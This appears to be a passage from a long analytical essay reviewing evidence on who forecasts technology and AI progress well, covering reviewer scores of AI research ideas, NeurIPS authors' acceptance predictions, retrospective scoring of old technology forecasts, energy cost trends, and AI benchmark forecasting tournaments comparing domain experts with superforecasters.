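Before anyone carried out the projects, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ideas by 1.2 points. Afterwards, they rated the human ideas 0.7 points higher. With only 43 projects, that 0.7-point gap could be due to chance, but the fall in the AI ideas' scores is too large to dismiss (p = 0.003 for effectiveness). On average, the reviewers' expectations had been roughly accurate for the human ideas and far too optimistic for the AI ones. Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered more factors when they had a finished experiment, and saw weaknesses that nobody had noticed in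 the proposal.

Within each group, the early scores also predicted the later ones poorly. The correlation was weak on most measures and moderately negative for excitement about the AI ideas. Some of this is noise in the reviewing, since each project had only four or five reviewers and a different panel might have scored it differently. The scores after execution are also an imperfect measure of an idea, because they depend partly on how well one researcher carried it out. Even so, a research director who had ranked these proposals by expert opinion would have learned little about which would work.

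### Authors predicting the fate of their own papers

A much larger study does divide AI researchers by seniority. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received 9,034 submissions in 2021. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked the authors to estimate the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. The survey included a reminder that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers in recent years.

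The median forecast of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, but the conference accepted only 25.8% of papers. More than 5% of the forecasts were 100%. Forecasts of up to 35% matched the actual acceptance rates well, but above that level they carried no information, so papers given a 90% chance were accepted no more often than papers given 40%. These authors had just read the base rate and disregarded it, much as Kahneman's textbook team did with theirs.

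Rastogi and colleagues used the conference's invitations as a proxy for seniority. They ranked authors invited to oversee reviewers as the most senior, followed by those invited to review, and then everyone else. The first group did slightly better than the second, with a Brier score of 0.33 against 0.36, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The remaining authors did worse than both, but Rastogi and colleagues had decided in advance not to test that gap because the group was so mixed.

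This is the best result for senior people in any of these studies. A natural explanation is that reviewers see many papers rejected, including decent ones, while first-time authors see only their own paper.

But the senior authors may have written papers that were more likely to be accepted. Suppose that two groups both give every paper a 70% chance, and that the conference accepts 35% of the first group's papers and 25% of the second's. Their Brier scores would be 0.35 and 0.39. The first group would score better by more than the gap between the overseers and the reviewers, even though both groups made the same forecasts. Rastogi and colleagues adjusted for gender and region, but that doesn't remove this problem.

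None of the groups forecast well. A forecast of 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19, far better than the most senior authors. Participants submitted only 27% of the possible forecasts, and the most senior authors were the least likely to reply, so those who did may not be typical. Despite a promise of confidentiality, some may also have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers.

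Acceptance is also noisy, which makes it hard to predict. Two separate committees that judged the same papers that year disagreed on 23% of them. Co-authors who ranked two of their joint papers disagreed 32% of the time about which was better. Authors therefore had good reason to predict close to the base rate, and junior authors' predictions seem to have been the furthest from it.

In an earlier and much smaller survey, which Rastogi and colleagues cite, 60 authors at two engineering education conferences predicted how reviewers would rate their papers. The survey found no relation between academic rank and accuracy.

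### From pressing keys to training models

The clearest evidence on how rank relates to forecasting skill comes from economists predicting how fast strangers would press two keys. Some of this evidence probably applies to AI research, though other parts are less likely to. Averaging five opinions should help wherever people make different mistakes, and citation counts don't measure forecasting skill in machine learning any more than they do in economics.

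Everyone has some experience of working for money, so an undergraduate can guess that 10 cents will motivate people more than 1 cent. Few people outside the field have any intuition about whether a new training method will beat an old one. The gap between AI researchers and the public should therefore be wider than the gap in the key-pressing experiment, at least for technical questions. (It needn't be wider for questions about people who use AI. In METR's trial of coding tools, machine-learning experts forecast the effect on developers no better than economists did.)

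DellaVigna and Pope gave every forecaster the same three results, which put professors and students on an equal footing. That makes it a fair test of judgement, but it removes the inside information that practitioners like Ana have.

Knowledge of machine learning may also go out of date faster than knowledge of what motivates people. When Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model whose knowledge ended in September 2021, it reached 53.7%, against 77% for GPT-4.1. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it both reasons better and has more recent knowledge of the field. If recent knowledge matters as much for people, a senior researcher who stopped running experiments a few years ago could be at a real disadvantage compared with one who still runs them. Comparing assistant and full professors of economics can't test this, because they do much the same work.

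Frequent feedback should help machine-learning researchers, but only if they see the results of ideas they didn't believe in. *rTaste* (2026) describes automated research systems that record a forecast for each hypothesis and then run full experiments only on the most promising ones, so nobody finds out whether the pessimistic forecasts were right. A research director who funds three proposals out of twenty has the same problem, because the director never learns whether the other seventeen would have worked.

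A fair test would give practitioners and managers the same unpublished machine-learning experiments to predict. The closest so far is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well people and AI systems choose experiments. Its 24 human participants had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with equal computing budgets and the same AI model to write the code. *TasteVal* judges AI systems against the best human attempt at each task, which is a demanding standard, but it does not compare senior researchers with junior ones.

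## Old technology forecasts checked against what happened

Researchers usually learn within months whether an experiment worked or a conference accepted their paper, but forecasts about AI in 2040 will take much longer to score. Old forecasts of other technologies can already be scored, and several researchers have checked how many came true.

### One forecast, several verdicts

In a retrospective study, researchers collect forecasts from old documents, discard those too vague to check, and judge which of the rest came true. They can then compare hit rates by forecasting method, source or horizon, which is the number of years between when a forecast was made and the date it was for.

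It can be hard to decide whether a forecast was correct. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast was wrong as written. But it was only 3% too high, and a grader who gives partial credit would call it mostly right.

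The level reached 380 in about 2005. Some studies accept any date within 30% of the forecast's horizon, here roughly 1992 to 2008, and would count this forecast as correct. A stricter grader might look at the change instead. The level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast implied a rise of 53 by 2000. The actual rise was 43, so the forecast overshot it by nearly a quarter.

That forecast was precise, but some others are too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it beat people at chess.

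### Hit rates from 14% to 76%

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). About 45% averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The experts gave good ratings to the business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and poor ratings to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

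Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more hits than they got. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, cites their remark that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. The remark is ambiguous, but they also published a list of "less likely" innovations, for which their odds imply chances of up to 83%, so innovations on the main list should have had chances above 83%. Giving all 100 innovations a 90% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance.

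Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, examined about 300 forecasts from many sources. They tested nine attributes, and only the forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones 14%.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned one of the same researchers to do a follow-up on forecasts looking ten or more years ahead. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including United Nations reports and NASA plans. The team could establish what had happened for 435 of them, and 35% of those were hits under the 30% rule. It read "likely" as a prediction that something would happen, and left out anything introduced by "may" or "could".

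Military forecasts did much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020, nearly all from the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists rated them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
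| Albright | 100, for 2000 | A good average rating from eight experts | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, ten years or more ahead | The same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | Existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Why the rates differ so much

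Much of the gap comes from the scoring rules. The Army scientists counted a technology as available if any advanced country had a tested prototype, had it in experimental use or offered it for sale. It didn't have to be common, and it could arrive at any time before the deadline.

The 30% rule penalises forecasts that come true too soon. In 1964 a panel convened by RAND predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka fits that description and dates from 1942, so Mullins recorded an error of 42 years, the largest in the dataset. The Army scientists' rule would have counted the same forecast as entirely true. Neither score is satisfactory, because the panel must have known about bazookas and presumably meant something else.

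Kott and Perconti also reported higher accuracy figures of 81%, counting every forecast rated at least half true, and 89%, counting those that pointed to a field with real progress and continuing investment. A forecast of a new weapon could pass the second test even if no one had finished the weapon after thirty years. Kott and Perconti, who were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, concluded that such forecasts can help in managing long-term research. They had some reason to want that conclusion, and their graders also worked for the Army.

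Accuracy also varied by subject. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, against less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing's long record, by 1967, of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters could extend. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others. Military forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, and those about guns, armour and vehicles 0.65. Nearly half of the military forecasts were about information technology, which raised the overall military average.

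It's less clear what horizon does. Mullins reports that it made no difference, with hit rates of 34% at ten years and 37% beyond twenty. But the 30% rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of seven years and a thirty-year forecast a window of nineteen. By the study's own model of random guessing, chance would produce 12% hits at ten years and 32% at thirty, so the ten-year forecasts beat chance easily and the longest ones hardly did. (Muehlhauser doesn't find this model of guessing convincing, but the longer forecasts get wider windows in any case.)

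Both studies that used the 30% rule concluded that forecasters are as likely to be too late as too early. In the later study, this conclusion is based on only the 236 forecasts, out of 423 analysed, with a known date of fulfilment. It leaves out forecasts that were overdue and still unfulfilled, which makes forecasters look a good deal less optimistic than they were. For example, NASA predicted fully recycling life support for large crews by 2000, and this still hadn't been achieved in 2018.

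### Who made the forecasts

None of these studies compares forecasters by role or rank. Albright's forecasts all come from one book by two prominent futurists. The attributes that mattered in the 2013 study were method and horizon, which describe the forecast rather than the forecaster. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast, including method, subject and type of publication, but not the forecaster's job.

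Kott and Perconti report that each of their graders had a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience, but they declined to compare the forecasters. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a defence analyst's book, the work of an Army study group and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. The novelist gave an aircraft an electromagnetic gun, while the analyst predicted that no such gun would be available, so one of them must have been wrong. Even a full comparison would provide little evidence of how well engineers who build weapons forecast.

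Mullins's figures for method look more useful, though two of them rest on few documents. Forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, those from computer models 38%, scenarios 30%, and expert panels 16%, which is below the 21% expected from guessing. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report. If that panel was unusually bold or its wording unusually hard to score, the low figure isn't evidence against experts in general. The trend forecasts came from three documents, with hit rates of 20%, 43% and 68%.

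The document with the 68% rate, a 1975 NASA study, is the closest thing in the collection to a set of practitioners' forecasts. According to Mullins's source notes, each forecast came from one person who was actively researching the technology. Of the 28 forecasts the team could check, 19 were hits. This suggests that people who work on a technology can forecast it well when they extend measured trends. But the volume covered information management, the easiest subject to forecast in the other studies, and there are no managers' forecasts on the same questions for comparison.

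Only one of the older studies directly tests whether technical knowledge goes with more accurate forecasts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those years with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

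This resembles the key-pressing experiment, in which economists who had written on a treatment's subject predicted its effect no better than others did. It is only limited evidence against practitioners being better forecasters, because a bench engineer and the head of a company can both be technical experts, so a result about expertise doesn't separate the effect of role from that of rank. The forecasters also didn't all answer the same questions, and the experts may have taken on harder ones.

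Muehlhauser gives several more reasons why such records are hard to learn from. Old forecasts rarely come with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline to compare them with, such as a poll of educated people from the same year. Hardly any of the forecasters expected anyone to score their forecasts, and Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind the best-known exercises, or their funders, ever did.

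Comparing forecasters by rank is also difficult because most surviving forecasts come from people who were prominent enough to publish. Libraries keep commission reports and books by famous futurists, but not the predictions junior engineers made in conversation.

### Energy experts against trend lines

Cost forecasts avoid many of these difficulties because they can be checked against recorded prices. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' estimates for six energy technologies with two very simple models. They generated forecasts from various past years and checked them against observed 2019 costs.

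One of the models, which they call Moore's law, assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year. At 10% a year, a technology loses about 65% of its cost in a decade. The other, Wright's law, ties cost to experience instead:

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the cost when total production to date was $x_0$, $C$ is the cost when total production reaches $x$, and $b$ measures how quickly the cost falls as production grows. Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same fraction. If that fraction is 20%, three doublings cut the cost to 51% of its starting value. Neither model uses any information about how a solar panel or a battery works.

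The models' central forecasts were closer to the real costs than the experts' forecasts were, and the models' ranges included the real costs more often. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) says that reviews of this kind commonly find that experts are overconfident, with outcomes falling outside their ranges too often.

Both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and market forces were changing the whole energy sector. Unlike a trend line, an expert might have anticipated a new subsidy, but evidently most experts did not expect enough change. The researchers caution in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. Six technologies affected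 by the same policies provide much less evidence than six independent ones would.

Experts may also have social reasons for caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast. If he is right, concern for their reputations made these forecasters more pessimistic about the technology, whereas Google's staff were optimistic about their deadlines. But falling costs may not continue. Solar prices rose in early 2021, when polysilicon became expensive, and Gambhir warned that costs might eventually stop falling.

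The comparison shows that a simple trend can beat specialists, but not which specialists were best. A related 2013 study by Laura Diaz Anadón, Gregory Nemet and Elena Verdolini did record where experts worked. Compared with academics, industry experts expected nuclear power in 2030 to cost 32% more, and public-sector experts expected it to cost 14% more. The people closest to building reactors were therefore the least optimistic. Nobody can check those estimates until 2030, and "industry" includes executives as well as engineers.

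### Dated predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study is the best-known attempt to check old forecasts about AI. Besides the mistaken claim about experts and non-experts that Grace corrected, it reported that more than a third of the predictions it examined put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. People often cite this as evidence that the forecasters just chose dates near enough to be exciting and far enough away to be safe.

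A sensible forecaster could also produce this suspicious pattern. If a breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year and nothing changes those odds, the median wait is 20 years, and it is still 20 years after a decade without the breakthrough. Repeating the same forecast is a mistake only if the forecasters had learned something in between that should have changed it.

Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are also nearly impossible to score fairly. Until it arrives, the only predictions that can be scored are those whose dates have passed, and all of them are misses. This makes the forecasters who gave the earliest dates look worst, whether they were programmers or professors.

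Forecasts of narrower abilities resolve sooner, which is one reason recent tournaments on AI progress use them. Muehlhauser suggests that it is easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it, because the economic incentives are to produce the ability. If that is right, outsiders can forecast abilities reasonably well, while practitioners' knowledge of methods should matter more for forecasting how machines will achieve them.

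### Are futurists' records fine or terrible?

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to readers who doubted that anyone can say much about the distant future. He had a stake in the result because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three famous science-fiction writers. Most of the predictions were about events at least 30 years away.

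Arb judged that Isaac Asimov got 44% of his predictions right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. These percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. If those count as failures, Asimov's figure drops to 35%. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964, Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would use their phone screens to study documents and photographs as well as to see callers.

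Karnofsky calls the overall record mediocre but not hopeless, and notes that the writers were guessing casually. He was also fairly lenient about the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Other people graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions and found that about as many of those for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

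A software engineer who graded several well-known futurists reached a far harsher verdict. An admirer had scored one list of Kurzweil's predictions as 86% accurate, but the engineer judged the same predictions as written and scored them at 7%. No other futurist with enough clear predictions to score got above 10%. The engineer objects to Karnofsky's reading on the grounds that a prediction that is only "weakly true" is false as stated. Karnofsky cares more about whether people can make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right, and a near miss has some value for that purpose. Part of their dispute is about what predictions are for, which more scoring can't settle.

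The engineer also compared the futurists with people inside the industry, which is more relevant to practitioners. A programmer at Amazon made nine predictions about software in 2004 and got about half of them right. Microsoft executives in the 1990s, some of them deeply technical, predicted in impressive detail how important the web would become. The engineer attributes these results to close knowledge of the subject and thinks the futurists knew only the buzzwords in theirs.

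That is not good evidence for hands-on knowledge, because the engineer picked the insiders from memory as people who had predicted well, while the futurists came from a ready-made list. The programmer also mostly forecast only five to ten years ahead. The Microsoft executives were managers, so if their success reflects more than selection, it is evidence that technical knowledge helps, but not that low rank does.

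## AI specialists and generalist forecasters in tournaments on AI progress

The Amazon programmer and the Microsoft executives look like good forecasters partly because somebody remembered their predictions. Forecasting tournaments avoid this selection effect because people register their probabilities before the outcome and the organisers score everyone. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and tournaments have now produced some resolved forecasts on shorter-term questions about AI.

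These tournaments mostly compare AI specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments. The organisers didn't separate practitioners from managers, so the results can show whether knowing the subject helps, but they give only indirect evidence of whether building AI systems does.

### Four benchmarks in 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 forecasters took part from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question. Steinhardt reviewed the first two years in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

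| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance of being right.

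The MATH result came from Google's model Minerva, which Google published on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low. But the same forecasters did not expect a score of 52% until 2025, so they were about three years too late regardless of the exact deadline.

Nobody knows how AI researchers would have done on these questions, because none of them registered a forecast. Steinhardt came closest to doing so. His group had created MATH, and in 2021 he wrote that he was surprised that the forecasters predicted more than 50% on it by 2025. A year later he concluded that the hired generalists had forecast better than he had. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than him, since his students thought he expected unusually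 fast progress, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because AI was so far from solving it.

Better generalists also underestimated progress. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

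### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were very similar and, in his judgement, slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did better than him on MATH, but the MMLU result was far above their whole range.

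Steinhardt had noticed the forecasters' mistake before the result came in. Of two recent language models, Minerva had extra training in mathematics, and Chinchilla had a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. He calculated that combining the two approaches would score 74.2% on MMLU. Hypermind's median forecast, for almost a year ahead, was 72.5%, so in effect the forecasters expected less progress than researchers could make by combining two published methods. Steinhardt pointed this out publicly four weeks before the question closed, but the final forecast was still much too low.

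This is a good example of how technical knowledge can improve a forecast without any secret information. (Hypermind's traders had other handicaps, though. One of them recalled that the software had limited how wide a range people could enter, and wondered whether some of the forecasts were a year old.)

Steinhardt had also recorded where he expected progress on MATH to come from, so he could check his reasons as well as his numbers. He later attributed about 8 points of the 18-point gain to training on step-by-step solutions, and most of the rest to a larger model with a better balance of size and data. He had predicted most of these sources and roughly how much each would contribute. He had forgotten that new models would train on more data, and that a new model could be worse than Minerva in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had less specialised training in mathematics.

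His reasons were mostly right, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But he is only one person forecasting two numbers, and he is a professor who runs a research group, so his record doesn't show how well junior staff forecast. He also didn't beat the Metaculus crowd, which anyone can join and which may well include AI researchers.

One forecaster in the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another reader of Steinhardt's review objected that a prediction market should encourage insider trading because it makes prices more accurate. A third replied that anyone who had promised to keep a secret must not trade on it. If most insiders skip such questions, as that forecaster did, tournaments will underestimate how much better practitioners could predict their own lab's results.

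### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger comparison from June to October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts (people the organisers chose for their knowledge of a subject) to forecast threats to humanity and many shorter-run developments, including AI progress. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

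By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

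| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These are presumably the chances that each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, or as early in the case of the gold medal. If so, a perfect forecaster wouldn't score 100%. Someone whose median forecast is exactly right gives 50%, and a calibrated forecaster averages about 50% over many questions. The experts' forecast for QuALITY was therefore very good, and their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were ordinary misses. The superforecasters missed badly on MATH and MMLU, and both groups missed badly on the gold medal. (So did others. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd, which did so well on MATH, still expected the gold medal to take about seven more years.)

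The two groups also differed on how much the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was about $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably cost around $60 million to train. But the "experts" in this comparison include people from outside AI, because few AI specialists had answered the questions.

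### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

The questions on climate technology may partly explain this, because the experts' forecasts on them were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less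 accurate on climate technology.

The tie is also less informative than it sounds, because the tournament was too small to detect a gap of this size. Suppose one compares the average scores of two equal groups, and wants an 80% chance of finding a true gap of 0.18 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.18^2} \approx 484.$$

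Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The tournament's full report counts 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters, though some later summaries swap the two numbers. With groups of that size, the chance of detecting such a gap was only about 21%. The organisers could have reliably detected a gap of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. A large difference in overall accuracy is therefore unlikely, but they could easily have missed a small one.

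More participants would only partly solve the problem, because everyone forecast the same 38 questions. Three of the four AI results in the table are language-model scores, so a faster or slower year in language-model research would have moved all three together. Newer exercises, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the 2025 AI Digest survey (analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*), are adding more questions.

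The gap between the groups matters little to someone who only wants a good forecast. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. Both groups also did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants in both groups did not beat either a forecast of "no change" or trend extrapolation, and even the median forecasts did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been far off for MATH, where the best score rose from 50% in mid-2022 to nearly 70% a year later. The baselines' overall success is therefore weak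 evidence that anyone could have forecast AI benchmarks without knowing about AI.

### Who the AI experts were

Only 32 of the 80 experts were AI experts. Another 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general, and the rest specialised in biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change. The organisers wrote to research laboratories, university departments and organisations working on existential risk, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose the applicants with the most expertise. Independent analysts then sorted those chosen into fields by their publications and work history.

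The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading company and university laboratories, graduate students, and think-tank researchers. The report doesn't state how many of the 32 had trained or tested AI systems, or how senior they were. Some were evidently practitioners, but others may have been experts on AI's risks or politics. So the tournament can't show whether Ana forecasts better than Ben. Even if the AI experts had clearly won, we wouldn't know which kind of expert was responsible.

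Many experts also left early. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the AI experts left at the same rate as experts overall, about 16 of them stayed to the end.

The superforecasters may have been a mixed group too. One participant, who had found the tournament through a blog and had no record as a superforecaster, believed the organisers had counted them as one. Another remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These are anecdotes, and the organisers may have removed the worst forecasts before scoring. But weak forecasters among the generalists would have made the experts look better.

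### Did the specialists know more, or just expect faster progress?

The simplest explanation for the AI results is that the specialists knew more. They knew which methods researchers had not yet combined, as Steinhardt did with Minerva and Chinchilla, and they heard about new results sooner. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva had reached 50% around the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had seen Minerva's result in time.

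That can't be the whole explanation, because by the final round, in October, everyone had had three months to find out about Minerva, and Steinhardt still thought the experts' forecasts were better. He reached that view in 2023, before anyone knew the 2024 scores, by comparing both groups with the latest Metaculus forecast. The results later confirmed his judgement.

Alternatively, the sample may have contained people who already expected fast progress in AI for reasons that had little to do with technical knowledge. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good, and many of its members have worried for years that AI could advance quickly and become dangerous. Of the experts, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential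 risks. Such a group would tend to give high probabilities to rapid progress, which was the right forecast in 2022.

If the experts had detailed knowledge of particular benchmarks, their advantage should be large on some questions and small on others. If they just expected faster progress in general, they should be more optimistic than the superforecasters by about the same amount on every question. A rough test is to convert each probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiply all the superforecasters' odds by the same number, and see how closely the results match the experts' odds.

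| Question | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' odds × 3.4 | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 26% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 21% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 46% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 7% | 8.6% |

A single adjustment reproduces all four of the experts' forecasts to within five percentage points. This pattern fits a general expectation of fast progress better than special insight into any one test. But there are only four questions, and a general expectation can also reflect knowledge. Someone who had spent 2021 and 2022 training language models and watched them steadily improve would have had good reason to raise every forecast.

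One superforecaster recalled that many of the others took the recent progress for the same kind of hype that had come before earlier disappointments in AI. Judging by past cases in this way is called taking the outside view, and it is usually good advice, as Kahneman's textbook team found out. But a forecaster has to choose which past cases to count. Seventy years of broken promises about AI gave reason to expect another disappointment, while language models' test scores since 2020 gave reason to expect rapid progress. Specialists were more likely to know about those scores.

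*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists did move more on at least one question, spending on the largest training run in 2030. They began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters, then lowered them by more than the superforecasters raised theirs.

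Before 2023, Steinhardt thought that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than generalists did, but he based this on informal conversations. The experts in the tournament wrote down formal probabilities, with some money at stake, and did better. He also suspects that researchers who agree to register forecasts are better informed than those who don't. A researcher's offhand remark about the future is probably a poor guide to what the same person could forecast with an hour's work.

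### A check from Metaculus

If the experts' advantage came mainly from expecting fast progress, they should lose it on questions where AI moved slowly. A Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 shows which questions those were. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the crowd's forecasts on the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

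The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks here too, but it overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also seemed to overestimate economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though less clearly. Over all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction. Someone who expected everything in AI to go faster than the crowd did would have done better than the crowd on benchmarks and worse on computing power and papers. All four AI results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's table are of the kind on which such a person does better.

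Prieto doubts that some of the other questions had much to do with AI progress. Some were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of new papers in a six-month period, which depends on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. So forecasters who were too optimistic about those indicators may not have been too optimistic about AI itself.

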